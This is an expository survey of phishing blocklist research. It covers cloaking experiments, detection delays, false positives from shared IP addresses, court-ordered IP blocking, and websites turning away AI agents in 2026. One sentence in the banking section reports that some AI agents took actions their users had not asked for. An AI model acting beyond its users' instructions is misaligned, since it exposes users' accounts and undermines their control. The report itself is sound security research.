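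Google listed none of the pages that waited for human behavior. The researchers put up 324 of them in six batches and reported them all, and crawlers made dozens of requests to the average site. SmartScreen listed 23, apparently because it misclassified the scrambled code of a puzzle as malicious software. In a later experiment that Doupé describes, 150 more sites of this kind produced no listings in Chrome or Opera and 21 in Microsoft's Edge. More reports would not have helped, because the blocklist operators already knew about the *PhishTime* sites and had failed to recognize them as phishing.

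Better reports did help with ordinary cloaking. Google had released a browser extension that let users attach a screenshot and other evidence to a report. The researchers put up two batches of sites that admitted only American visitors, then reported one batch through the extension and the other as bare addresses. Google listed 90.7 percent of the first batch and 20.4 percent of the second. Crawlers had received the phishing page from half the sites in the second batch, so even a successful visit often did not lead to a listing. Google took longer to list the sites reported with evidence, at a median of more than ten hours, compared with 38 minutes for the few bare addresses it listed. The researchers ran the comparison only once, with just 54 sites per batch, but the 70-point gap is too large to blame on chance.

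Phones remained poorly protected. Chrome and Safari on phones warned about 57.8 percent of the sites that used no evasion. They warned about none of the sites that showed their false login page only to phones, although Google had listed all of these sites for desktop browsers.

### Detection inside the browser

A check that runs in the victim's browser avoids much of the problem with crawlers, because it examines the page that the victim receives. Chrome has had such a check since 2008. The browser downloads a small machine-learning model that scores each page on features such as its address, structure and wording. Newer versions also compare the page's appearance with known targets of phishing. If the score passes a threshold, Chrome warns the user and sends the address to Google, which decides whether to add it to the list for everyone.

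Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, studied Chrome's client-side phishing detection for three years. In May 2020, they opened 300 real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reports. Chrome scored only 66 percent of them and recognized 14 percent of those it scored, or about 9 percent of the total. It failed to score the rest because the model did not load, the browser missed its half-second limit for extracting features, or something else went wrong. The published figures are not entirely consistent, since in another test in the same study the model's miss rate in May 2020 was 96 percent, and 14 percent was the detection rate of a later version. By either set of figures, the model missed at least 86 percent of the pages it scored.

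The researchers also planted 490 sites of their own in May 2020 to see whether Chrome's check helped Google discover sites that nobody had reported. They opened all the sites in Chrome but reported only 315. Within a week, desktop Chrome was blocking 310 of the reported sites, including almost all the cloaked ones. It was blocking only one of the 175 unreported sites, so Chrome's check had contributed almost nothing to discovery.

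By April 2023 it was contributing more. The researchers planted 245 new sites and reported none of them.

| Unreported sites, April 2023 | Planted | Listed within a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Login page, no cloaking, Standard Protection | 70 | 34 |
| Login page, no cloaking, Enhanced Protection | 35 | 23 |
| Login page, cloaking, either setting | 70 | 4 |
| No login page at first, either setting | 70 | 0 |

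Enhanced Protection is an optional setting that sends Google more data about the pages a user visits. It did better than the default setting, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Google was also slow to list the sites. It listed none of them in the first 30 minutes and about 10 percent of the uncloaked login pages in the first hour.

The sites without a login page asked visitors to scan a QR code or take some other step before reaching the login form. Chrome's check missed all 70 of these sites, which suggests that it depended heavily on finding the form.

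### What operators changed

Researchers disclosed these weaknesses to the operators, and several acted. The clearest improvement was in blocking the phone-only sites. No browser blocked any in 2018, but desktop browsers using Google's list blocked all of them in 2019. *PhishTime* reported its sites more widely, but that cannot fully explain the change, because Google also received direct reports in the earlier test.

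Google also repaired the fault that had suppressed warnings on phones, but the 2019 results show that the repair was incomplete. In the 2020 experiment by Pourmohamad and colleagues, Chrome on phones blocked only 35 of the 175 cloaked sites they reported. By April 2023, its coverage matched that of desktop Chrome.

PayPal fixed its detection system after *PhishTime* revealed the failure in September 2019. Opera added new sources of phishing addresses, which also helped remove the differences between its phone and desktop warnings. The link-shortening service bit.ly did not respond. In the first round, it had disabled nearly all the researchers' redirecting links, taking more than 11 hours on average, but it disabled only one in the later rounds.

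These faults lasted for months because nobody tested the lists regularly. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes a permanent service that would record how long each reported address takes to reach the browsers' lists.

Google's largest change since then came in 2024, when it began checking addresses against a list on its servers. According to SC Magazine's *More robust Google Chrome Safe Browsing protections introduced*, Google expected this to stop 25 percent more phishing attempts. Google acknowledges that the default setting still protects only against sites it has already confirmed as unsafe, and it recommends Enhanced Protection against sites that are very new or hide from its crawlers.

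*Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* (Ackerman and Li, 2025) reports that more than a billion people now use Enhanced Protection. It describes models that compare a page's address and contents with those of trusted sites, and states that users are twice as safe from phishing and other scams as under the default setting. It does not explain how Google measured this or give the number of attacks that get past the default setting. If "twice as safe" means half as many successful attacks, the remaining risk depends on that number.

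### From planted sites to real ones

Experiments with planted sites measure how well an operator handles sites it knows about. An operator's coverage of all phishing sites is the share it discovers multiplied by the share of those it lists. If it lists 93 percent of the sites it knows about but discovers only half of all sites, its coverage is 46.5 percent. The 2020 Chrome experiment shows how much a report can matter, since nearly all the reported sites were listed and almost none of the others were.

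Criminals don't report their own phishing sites, but they send out thousands of emails, which can alert spam filters, and their victims complain. Planted sites produce none of these signals, so unreported planted sites may be harder to discover than real phishing sites. The experiments also cannot measure how much harm a two-hour delay causes, because that depends on when victims visit, and planted sites have no victims.

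The test sites in *PhishFarm* and *PhishTime* imitated only PayPal, which criminals target so often that operators have had plenty of practice recognizing the fakes. The researchers also kept their sites up for a full week, and in *PhishTime* they used a Google reporting channel that was not open to the public.

Planting the sites probably did not inflate the results much. Of the 4,393 real PayPal phishing addresses that Oest and colleagues followed, only about 4 percent remained that the lists had failed to catch promptly. But recent studies with a wider range of real sites have found much lower coverage.

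*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses that the APWG had collected, covering 1,654 brands. Google listed 18.4 percent of them, after an average of 4.5 days. This is hard to reconcile with *PhishTime*, in which Google listed 98.1 percent of the planted sites that the researchers reported only to the APWG. Lee and colleagues believe that Google has no access to the APWG's data, which may be true now but does not fit the earlier result. They also used the version of Google's list that browsers download, so they would have missed any site that was only on the server's list. Half of the real sites were offline within about five and a half hours, so Google had much less time to list them than the week it had for the planted ones. The 18.4 percent figure therefore probably understates what Chrome blocks today.

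A test from October 2026 avoids the problem with the downloaded list because the researchers opened each site in the browser. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to investigate websites on newly certified domains, and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. They visited each site in Chrome with Enhanced Protection as soon as the system identified it. Chrome showed a warning for 16.3 percent of the sites, SmartScreen for 15.2 percent, and two popular browser extensions, from Malwarebytes and Norton, for 16.0 and 20.1 percent. At least one of the four tools showed a warning for 27.5 percent.

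The researchers reported every site immediately. A week later, Chrome's coverage had risen to 33.0 percent, still far below the figures for planted sites. Some of the scam sites went offline during that week, which gave Google less time to list them, but most stayed online. Reporting therefore seems much less effective against ordinary scam sites than against imitations of PayPal's login page.

The type of scam explains much of the difference. Chrome initially warned about 44.1 percent of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details, but only 7.9 percent of the 3,108 others, such as fake shops, loan offers and employers. Many of these other sites have no fake login page for a crawler to recognize, and an investigator may have to visit several pages or check a company's claims elsewhere to confirm the fraud. An AI agent that shops or books accommodation for its user could easily encounter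 such sites. Chrome initially warned about 12.5 percent of the online purchase scams and 5.4 percent of the rental scams.

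## What records of real phishing attacks show about delay

To find out how much harm phishing sites do before they are blocklisted, other researchers have looked for traces of real attacks, such as requests in a company's server logs, links in old tweets and the dates on which criminals registered their domains. But they rarely know exactly when an attack began, and they cannot study attacks that nobody noticed.

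### Victims before and after detection

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came closest to observing victims as they reached phishing pages. Many phishing pages load their images, fonts and scripts from the servers of the company they imitate, partly because security tools can recognize a phishing page by the names of copied files. When a victim opens such a page, the browser requests these files from the real company's servers, and the request usually identifies the phishing page. Some phishing pages also redirect victims to the real site afterward, which leaves a similar trace.

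The researchers worked with a large financial company, which Lee and colleagues identify as PayPal, and collected these requests from October 2018 through September 2019. They kept those that matched phishing addresses known to the APWG or the company, which left 19.4 million requests involving 404,628 addresses. In 4.8 million cases, a cookie or device identifier linked the visitor to one of the company's customers. The study's summary describes these visits as 4.8 million victims, but the average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people was probably much lower. Another 10.8 million requests came from visitors whom the company could not identify. Some were criminals testing their pages, but many were probably victims.

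To build a timeline, Oest and colleagues used only customers whose accounts a criminal later entered or used for a fraudulent transaction. They defined detection as the moment an address first appeared in one of the two phishing feeds. The average attack went as follows:

| Event | Time relative to detection |
|---|---:|
| First visit by a non-victim, probably the criminal | 9 h 42 min before |
| First victim's visit | 8 h 44 min before |
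| Browser warnings reach their full effect | about 7 h after |
| Last victim's visit | 12 h 26 min after |

The attack lasted 21 hours from first to last victim, and browser warnings reached their full effect nearly 16 hours in. In the study, 62.73 percent of victims came before detection and 37.73 percent of victim traffic came after it. These figures add up to slightly more than 100, so one is probably a misprint, but either way most victims came before detection. A blocklist that depended on these feeds would not have protected them, even if it had listed every address instantly after detection.

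The researchers estimated the effect of warnings by comparing browsers. For each hour after detection, they calculated the share of successful attacks that hit people whose browsers had built-in warnings, and compared it with the share just before detection. A general decline in visits doesn't distort this comparison, because it affects protected and unprotected browsers alike. The share fell to 72 percent of its earlier level after one hour and 44 percent after two. It kept falling until about the seventh hour and then stayed below 10 percent, so the warnings evidently worked well once they appeared.

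Faster reports from the public would help, but people are slow to report. When customers forwarded phishing emails to the company, the first report came an average of 9.6 hours after the email campaign began.

When the researchers grouped the addresses by domain, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13 percent of visits by known customers. A list that caught every attack except that tenth would catch 90 percent of attacks but cover only about 11 percent of those visits. The largest attack used a single hijacked domain for 259 days and drew 145,306 visits, while another drew 49,627 in one day. The researchers reported some of these large attacks, but by the time the lists had added the reported addresses, the criminals had moved to other folders or subdomains.

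At least 7.42 percent of the known customers who visited a phishing page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit, although some lost money within an hour. The company could therefore still protect many people after the visit by securing their accounts, and the researchers flagged tens of thousands of visits for this purpose. This works for stolen passwords because a company can reset them, but it would not help someone whose AI agent had sent private documents to a criminal.

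The data cover only one company, and only 39.1 percent of the known phishing hostnames that imitated it. They miss phishing sites that used their own copies of the images, unless those sites linked to the real one in some other way. Lee and colleagues point to later research in which most phishing sites did not load files from the imitated brand, so this sample may be unusual. The timeline also omits attacks that never reached a feed and anything more than a week before or after a report. Both omissions probably make detection look faster than it was.

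### How long phishing sites stay online

Lee and colleagues studied a much wider range of brands, but they could observe only the sites, not the victims. Their crawler visited each of the 286,237 addresses from the APWG every 30 minutes and stopped checking a site after three failures in a row. The median site lasted 5.46 hours, while the mean was 54 hours because a minority survived for weeks. The median was 1.76 hours for imitations of the US Postal Service and 8.68 hours for imitations of Facebook.

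These lifetimes are counted from the APWG's report, not from the site's launch. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people may visit earlier, but they call this period minimal and cite *Sunrise to Sunset*. However, *Sunrise to Sunset* found an average of nearly nine hours between the first victim's visit and detection, and most victims visited in that time. The averages come from different samples, so they shouldn't be added together, but a typical site may well spend longer online before the report than after it.

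Google's delay is also measured from a late start, the time when the address was reported. The median delay for the 18.4 percent of addresses that Google listed was 5.8 hours, but a small number of very late listings raised the mean to 4.5 days.

Lee and colleagues also report a figure of 83.93 percent, which they describe in two ways. In some passages it is the share of listings that Google added after the site had gone offline, which would make most listings useless. In another it is the share of sites that had gone offline before the average listing time of 4.5 days. The second description fits better with another of their results, that about 16 percent of the sites Google listed were still online after 4.5 days. If the second description is right, the figure doesn't show how many listings came too late, because most listings came much sooner than the average.

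The sites that Google listed had lasted a median of 7.9 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the others. Short-lived sites probably attract fewer victims, so Google's list might cover a larger share of victims than of addresses, but Lee and colleagues had no data on victims to test this.

### From tweet to listing

*Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) measured how long malicious links were available on Twitter before Google added them to its blocklist. The researchers collected 182 million tweets containing links in October and November 2017 and repeatedly checked the links against the blocklist. Of the links first tweeted in October, 3,273 appeared on it as phishing or similar deception within a month before or after the tweet. Most of these took between 18 and 26 days to be listed.

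Seven domains accounted for 76 percent of those links. When the researchers removed them, most of the remaining links had reached the list within six hours. Google can list a whole site with one entry, and every old link to the site then matches, so one late decision can look like hundreds of late listings. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that some sites may have been harmless when people tweeted them and become dangerous only later, in which case Google was not late.

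The harm was harder to estimate. The accounts that tweeted links to the seven domains had a combined 131 million followers, but few followers click on any particular link. In one case, an account with 3.7 million followers tweeted a malicious link that received 276 clicks that week. Google listed it 18 days after the tweet. By then the clicks had stopped, apparently because the link-shortening service Bitly had blocked the link. Click counts are a better guide. In October, 376 Bitly links that led to listed addresses received 991,012 clicks, including any after the listing.

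The study counts only links that Google eventually listed, so it can't show what Google missed. It also excludes links listed more than a month after the tweet, so its results leave out the longest delays.

### From registration to listing

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, found the longest delays because they measured from the date a domain was registered. They studied 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024, and obtained registration dates for 76 percent of them. The median time from registration to listing was 42.4 days, and the mean was 286.2 days.

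The researchers classified two-thirds of the domains as registered by criminals and the rest as legitimate domains that criminals had hijacked. The median was 16.3 days for the first group and 86 days for the second. The 86-day figure is of little use for judging blocklists, since a legitimate site may operate for years before a criminal breaks into it. The classification is also doubtful. The researchers treated a domain as hijacked if it showed none of their signs of criminal registration, such as containing a brand name or a random-looking name. More than half of the supposedly hijacked domains that imitated the Russian retailer Ozon ended in .tk, where registration was free until 2023, so criminals probably registered many of them themselves.

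Even when a criminal registers the domain, they may wait a long time before using it for phishing, because an older domain looks less suspicious. The *PhishTime* domains, for example, were six months old at launch, so measuring from registration would have given a delay of about six months instead of about an hour.

Differences between brands are hard to interpret for the same reason. The median delay was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring may explain the fast detections. But nearly half of the Microsoft domains were in the hijacked group, which means many of them may have been old.

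Registration dates are more useful for judging whether the companies that sell domains could intervene earlier. Those companies were slow to act even after a domain was listed, leaving it registered for another 11.5 days on average. The phishing pages had often gone long before then, judging by the lifetimes Lee and colleagues measured.

### Why published delays disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when each study starts and stops its clock.

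| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sunrise to Sunset* | First victim's visit | Appearance in a phishing feed | Mean 8 h 44 min |
| Lee and colleagues | APWG report | Google's listing | Median 5.8 h, mean 4.5 days |
| Bell and colleagues | First tweet | Google's listing | 18–26 days for most October links |
| Lim and colleagues | Domain registration | Appearance on a blocklist | Median 42.4 days, mean 286.2 days |

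Suppose a criminal registers a domain on March 1 and puts a phishing page on it at 8 a.m. on March 30. The first victim visits at 9 a.m., the APWG receives a report at 6 p.m. and Google adds the page to its blocklist at 7 p.m. Google listed the page one hour after the report, ten hours after the first victim's visit and 29 days after registration. All three figures are correct, but only the ten-hour figure shows how long victims went without a warning.

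Other studies measure time from when a domain is listed. *INFERMAL* (2025), an analysis of domains that criminals registered, defines a domain's "uptime" as the time from its listing until someone disables it in the domain name system. A domain with a short uptime may therefore have caused harm for a long time before it was listed.

Mean delays can also mislead because a few very late listings can dominate them. If Google lists nine pages after one hour and a tenth after 40 days, the median delay is one hour but the mean is about four days. The median better describes a typical page, but it can hide serious harm if the late listings include the largest attacks.

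The measured length of an attack also depends on what counts as one attack. *Sunrise to Sunset* reports an average of 21 hours in its main timeline, but 13.55 days when addresses are grouped by domain. If a criminal replaces each blocked page with another on the same domain, grouping by domain turns several short attacks into one long attack.

Average delay covers only the pages that a blocklist eventually lists, so Lee and colleagues' figures for Google's speed leave out the 81.6 percent of addresses that Google never listed. A blocklist operator could improve its average by ignoring the pages that take longest to verify.

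### Comparison with planted sites

*Sunrise to Sunset* agrees fairly well with the experiments on planted sites, allowing for the different points from which they measure delay. In *PhishTime*, Google blocklisted the typical simple page about an hour after it was reported and the typical redirected page after nearly three hours. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, which studied real victims, browser warnings more than halved the relative success of attacks within two hours of detection. Both studies involved imitations of the same company in overlapping periods. Together they suggest that most of the harmful delay came before anyone reported the page, so faster discovery would have helped more than faster verification.

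Google can also list real phishing sites quickly without a report from researchers. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, followed phishing links on Twitter and Facebook for six months from November 2022. They checked Google's list every ten minutes and did not report the links to blocklists. Google listed 74.2 percent of the phishing sites that had their own domains, a median of 51 minutes after the researchers first saw the link. A machine-learning model selected these sites and some were probably harmless, so the true coverage may have been higher.

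Google did much worse with phishing pages on free website builders such as Weebly and Google Sites. It listed only 18.4 percent of them, with a median delay of six hours. A page on one of these services shares the service's long-established domain and security certificate, so it looks older than it is and doesn't appear as a new site in public certificate logs. Many of the pages are also set not to be indexed by search engines.

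Hosting could therefore explain part of the low coverage that Lee and colleagues found. About 45 percent of the domains in their takedown analysis were on web-hosting services. If Google had listed 18.4 percent of those and 74.2 percent of the rest, as in Saha Roy and colleagues' data, its overall coverage would have been about 49 percent. Lee and colleagues found overall coverage of 18.4 percent, so other causes must matter too, such as their use of the downloaded version of Google's list.

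Reports to blocklist operators probably help as well. *PhishLang* (2024), a study of a phishing detector that runs in the browser, sent operators every address that existing tools had missed. Google's coverage of pages that used JavaScript to avoid detection then rose from 35 to 73 percent. Google might have found some of these pages anyway, and the study had no group of unreported pages for comparison.

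The response to the scam sites that Kaur and colleagues reported was much slower than in *PhishTime*. Google confirmed that the reports had helped it identify 83 of the 4,042 sites. Chrome took a median of about 30 hours to start showing warnings for sites that impersonated banks and card companies, and 96 hours for online purchase scams.

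## How often lists block the innocent

A blocklist can let nearly every harmless page through and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose people make a million page visits, ten of them to harmful pages. The blocklist stops two of those ten and wrongly blocks one in every 100,000 harmless visits, which comes to about ten wrong blocks. About ten of its 12 blocks, or 83 percent, are therefore mistakes.

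The mistakes dominate because harmful visits are so rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. The share of mistaken blocks changes quickly with the error rate:

| Harmless visits wrongly blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | 33% |

Even if a list stopped all ten harmful visits, half of its blocks would be mistakes at an error rate of one in 100,000. Email is different because so much of it is spam. If half of a million incoming messages were spam, a list that caught a fifth of the spam, with the same error rate, would block 100,000 spam messages and five legitimate ones.

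Someone who opens 100 pages a day would be wrongly blocked only about once every three years. But five in six warnings in this example are false, so anyone who sees one has to decide whether to believe it. An AI agent may open far more pages than a person, so wrong blocks can accumulate over a long task.

The ten wrong blocks could also all come from one bad entry for a popular site. A list could have thousands of bad entries that cause no wrong blocks because nobody visits those sites.

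Lists block the innocent for three main reasons. Compilers may list something that was never harmful, or leave an entry in place after the harm ends. An entry can also be correct and current but rely on an identifier that harmful and innocent users share, such as an IP address used by a thousand people. Better verification prevents wrong entries and faster expiry removes stale ones, but a shared identifier usually has to be replaced with a narrower one.

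### Wrong entries

Phishing lists contain few wrong entries, and the tools that Sheng and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 13,458 legitimate addresses. But that sample is too small to show that most of a tool's warnings are correct. A tool that wrongly flagged one legitimate address in 4,500 would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. At that error rate, the list in the example would wrongly block about 220 visits for the two it rightly stopped. The true rate is probably much lower, since operators have good reason to avoid blocking the popular sites that receive most visits.

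Operators could list more pages, and list them sooner, if they required less proof, but they would also block more legitimate sites. The most sensitive tool in the 2006 tests by Zhang and colleagues flagged so many legitimate sites that it would have been unusable for ordinary browsing.

Schools and libraries can choose how strict their web filters are. Many in the United States install filters because a law passed in 2000 requires them for some federal subsidies. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) imitated teenagers' web searches and sorted the results into health information, pornography and other material. They then tested seven filters at different settings, including six that schools and libraries commonly used.

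| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked 17 times as many health sites as the loosest, but only four percentage points more pornography. Some of the extra blocks may have been deliberate, since strict settings cover wider categories of material, but a librarian who chose the strictest setting to keep out pornography gained little.

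The errors behind the 1.4 percent average were also concentrated on certain topics. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites found by searching for terms such as "condoms" and "safe sex". These sites most resemble what the filters were meant to block, and the people who need them encounter most of the errors. An agent researching computer viruses under a blocklist of malicious sites could face a similar problem, because pages about malware share much of their vocabulary, and sometimes their files, with pages that spread it.

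### Addresses that many people use

A person kept getting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, on websites that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for many sites and screens their visitors. The person shared a public IP address with many others, one of whom was sending spam, and several blocklists had listed the address. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* to introduce the first large attempt to count such addresses on public lists. They point out that Cloudflare's advice to get a new address is impossible or too expensive for many users to follow.

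Network address translation lets home routers and internet providers put several devices behind one public address. To find these shared addresses, the researchers ran a crawler on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose members pass on other members' IP addresses and port numbers, which distinguish connections at the same address. Two port numbers at one address can mean two users, or one user whose port number has changed. The crawler therefore sent a message to every known port at the address. It counted the address as shared only if different ports replied with different user identifiers.

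Providers also reassign addresses to other customers, so a correct entry can become stale. To find these addresses, the researchers used logs from RIPE Atlas, a project that places small measuring devices on people's networks. Each device has a permanent identifier, so the logs show when its address changes. Of about 15,700 devices, 629 had received at least eight addresses within one network over 16 months and kept each for a day or less on average. The researchers assumed that the provider treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses in the same way.

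They then checked 151 public lists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. The lists contained 2.2 million addresses, of which 29,700 were shared and 22,700 were in blocks that providers reassigned daily. About 60 percent of the lists had at least one shared address, and 53 percent had at least one reassigned address.

Those counts are only about 1.3 and 1.0 percent of all listed addresses, but the methods miss many cases. The crawler can't detect a shared address unless two people behind it are using BitTorrent at the same time, and the measuring devices are mostly in Europe and North America. The estimate is higher if we count only the blocks in which a measuring device had held an address. Those contained 53,700 listed addresses, 42 percent of them in blocks where addresses were reassigned daily. That percentage is probably too high, because devices that often change address pass through many blocks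 and so are counted many times.

For 68.5 percent of the shared addresses, the crawler found only two active users, and for 97.8 percent it found fewer than ten. The most it found at one address was 78. These user counts are minimums, since most people behind an address don't use BitTorrent.

Ramanathan and colleagues conclude that a listing can affect as many as 78 legitimate users for as many as 44 days. The study doesn't show that both maximums came from the same address. At least one of the 78 users presumably caused the listing. The 44-day figure may be too low, because the second monitoring period lasted only that long and some entries stayed listed throughout.

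Most entries disappeared much sooner. Reassigned addresses stayed on the lists for an average of three days, compared with nine for all listed addresses and ten for shared ones. Three days is still too long if the provider reassigns the address every day. By the second day, the spammer may have a new, unlisted address and another customer may have the old one, so the list blocks the innocent customer and misses the spammer.

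### What network operators do with the lists

The study counted addresses on lists, not people who could not reach a site, so the damage depends on how networks use the lists. In the summer of 2019, the researchers surveyed 65 network operators, whose networks ranged from 100 users to more than 10 million. Some 85 percent used lists from outside their own organization, typically two paid and ten public ones, and 59 percent blocked listed addresses directly. Another 35 percent used the lists to divert traffic to more sophisticated systems for further checks, according to APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), a summary that Ramanathan wrote for the Asia-Pacific address registry. (The study itself puts the figure at slightly under 35 percent.)

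An operator that diverts a suspect visitor can correct the list's mistake, whereas one that blocks directly can't.

Only 34 of the 65 operators answered the questions about causes of error. Of these, 26 said that reassigned addresses made lists less accurate, and 19 said the same of carrier-grade sharing, in which an internet provider puts many households behind one address. The published figures of 76 and 56 percent exclude those who skipped the questions. Even if none of those operators had seen a problem, the shares of all 65 would be 40 and 29 percent, which is still a lot of operators who know that their lists are sometimes wrong. Some operators had added manual exceptions for addresses they believed to be reassigned. One checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers.

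Ramanathan and colleagues propose using a "greylist" of reused addresses alongside the blocklist. An operator would send visitors on both lists to a slower check instead of refusing them. The researchers would still block every address on the blocklist during an attack that floods a network with traffic, because the harm is immediate and large, but would use the greylist for spam, where a delayed message does little damage. The approval request in an agent's three-way gate is a similar compromise, except that the user does the further check.

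### When a thousand subscribers look like one

Carrier-grade sharing has grown because the older and still common IP address format allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Giotsas and Fayed, working at Cloudflare, studied the consequences in *One IP address, many users*. They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 addresses known to be shared this way, 180,000 belonging to VPNs and other relays, and nearly 900,000 with a single subscriber. It labeled 98 percent of the test addresses correctly.

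They then compared how websites using Cloudflare treated the two kinds of address. Automated programs made an average of 7 percent of the requests from carrier-shared addresses and 13.1 percent of those from other addresses. Yet the websites limited the rate of requests from the shared addresses three times as often.

A rate limit counts requests per address, so a thousand people sharing an address and reading one page each look the same as one program reading a thousand pages. This can happen even when the compilers have made no mistakes and every entry is current, because an address doesn't correspond to a person. The threefold difference understates the burden on people because it compares addresses, and each shared address may have hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind it.

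The burden falls mainly on poorer countries. North American and European organizations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so providers elsewhere have fewer addresses for more customers. Giotsas and Fayed found that African providers relied heavily on address sharing and put more users behind each address than providers on other continents.

They report that Cloudflare's own bot detection is resilient to this bias and that the rules its customers set cause the problem. Cloudflare has an interest in that conclusion, though the similar median bot rates for shared and unshared addresses (4.8 and 4.7 percent) give it some support.

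### Blocking 14 websites in Austria

Websites share IP addresses too, and on a much larger scale than people do. In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered the country's internet providers to block 11 of Cloudflare's addresses because copyright holders wanted to shut off access to 14 websites. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) reports that the order made thousands of unrelated sites unreachable in Austria over two days. Even if there were only 2,000 of them, more than 99 percent of the blocked sites had nothing to do with the case.

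Russia also blocked shared IP addresses for years. A Slovak nonprofit, the European Information Society Institute, counted 6,522,629 blocked internet resources there in June 2017 and concluded that 97 percent were not the intended targets, about 34 for each one that was. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the owner of a site that was blocked only because it shared an address with a targeted site.

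In September 2022, Cloudflare looked up 255 million domain names and found them on about 16 million addresses. The average of 16 names per address is a poor guide to the risk of blocking innocent sites, because the names are spread so unevenly. Cloudflare found only one name on about 44 percent of the addresses, while just 100 addresses held almost half of all the names, an average of more than a million each. Blocking an address picked at random would often affect a single site, but courts start with a site they want blocked, and a site picked at random is quite likely to be on one of the crowded addresses.

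Blocking an IP address may also fail to stop its target, because a website can move to a new address at any time. Blocking the domain name is more precise, although it still blocks the legitimate pages on a hijacked site or a free website builder.

People who can't reach a blocked site often don't know that it is blocked. In Austria, Cloudflare's support staff received complaints and at first mistook the problem for a partial internet outage. When a DNS service blocks a name, it often replies that the name does not exist, so an agent may conclude that the site has closed or that the address is wrong. Standard error codes for blocked, censored and filtered names have existed since 2020, but few services use them.

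### Websites that turned agents away

In the autumn of 2026, other people's lists blocked users of AI agents. Even if an agent's own allowlist permits a shop, the purchase goes through only if the shop's rules about visitors also permit the agent.

Many of the refusals were deliberate. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Meta refused, and customers who sent Muse to the site received an automatic message about unauthorized access, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026).

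Banks followed in October. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) names Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab. Some customers had given agents their login details, and some agents reportedly took actions their users had not asked for. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said admitting any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the company blocked agents to keep control over how customers log in and what they experience. He receives a daily count of the blocks and said there were not many.

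Whether these refusals count as over-blocking depends on who defines harm. A customer who told an agent to pay a bill would see a harmless request refused. The bank can answer that it never agreed to deal with the agent and can't tell whether the agent is following instructions. Morgan Stanley blocked third-party agents although, according to a person familiar with the matter, it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Its rule uses a shared key, "third-party agent", that covers both obedient and disobedient agents. Unlike the Austrian court, the bank chose such a broad key deliberately. Amazon's motives are harder to judge because it also competes with Meta over who controls the customer's shopping.

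Other refusals happened by accident, even on sites that wanted the agent's business. On November 17, Google published instructions for site owners who want to admit Google-Agent, the name its agents use when they browse for a person. In *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent*, Rijo (2026) explains that a site should check the name in the request, compare the IP address with Google's published list and, for some requests, verify a cryptographic signature. A site that does all this and adds a rule allowing the agent can still block it.

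One reason is the rate limit per IP address. Requests for many different users leave Google from the same pool of addresses, so the site's limiter treats them as one visitor sending too many requests. Giotsas and Fayed found the same error with carrier-shared addresses. The allow rule doesn't prevent it, because the limiter is a separate check that uses a different key. CAPTCHAs within a page and filters on add-to-cart requests can also stop the agent. An agent might therefore browse a shop without trouble and fail only when it tries to buy something.

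Agents that don't identify themselves are harder to admit. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that many run on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, and send the same generic browser name as millions of ordinary visitors. Signatures could distinguish them, but only if their developers choose to sign. Without signatures, a site owner who wants to admit shoppers' agents but keep out scrapers (programs that copy content in bulk) has to guess from behavior. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, lists being mistaken for scrapers among the reasons agents get blocked, along with security measures and manual blocks.

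An outsider can't always tell whether a site has blocked an agent deliberately or by accident. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), an excerpt from a report by The Verge, mentions users whose agents could no longer reach Cars.com and Amtrak. The companies might have decided to block agents quietly, or a filter might have changed without anyone there thinking about agents.

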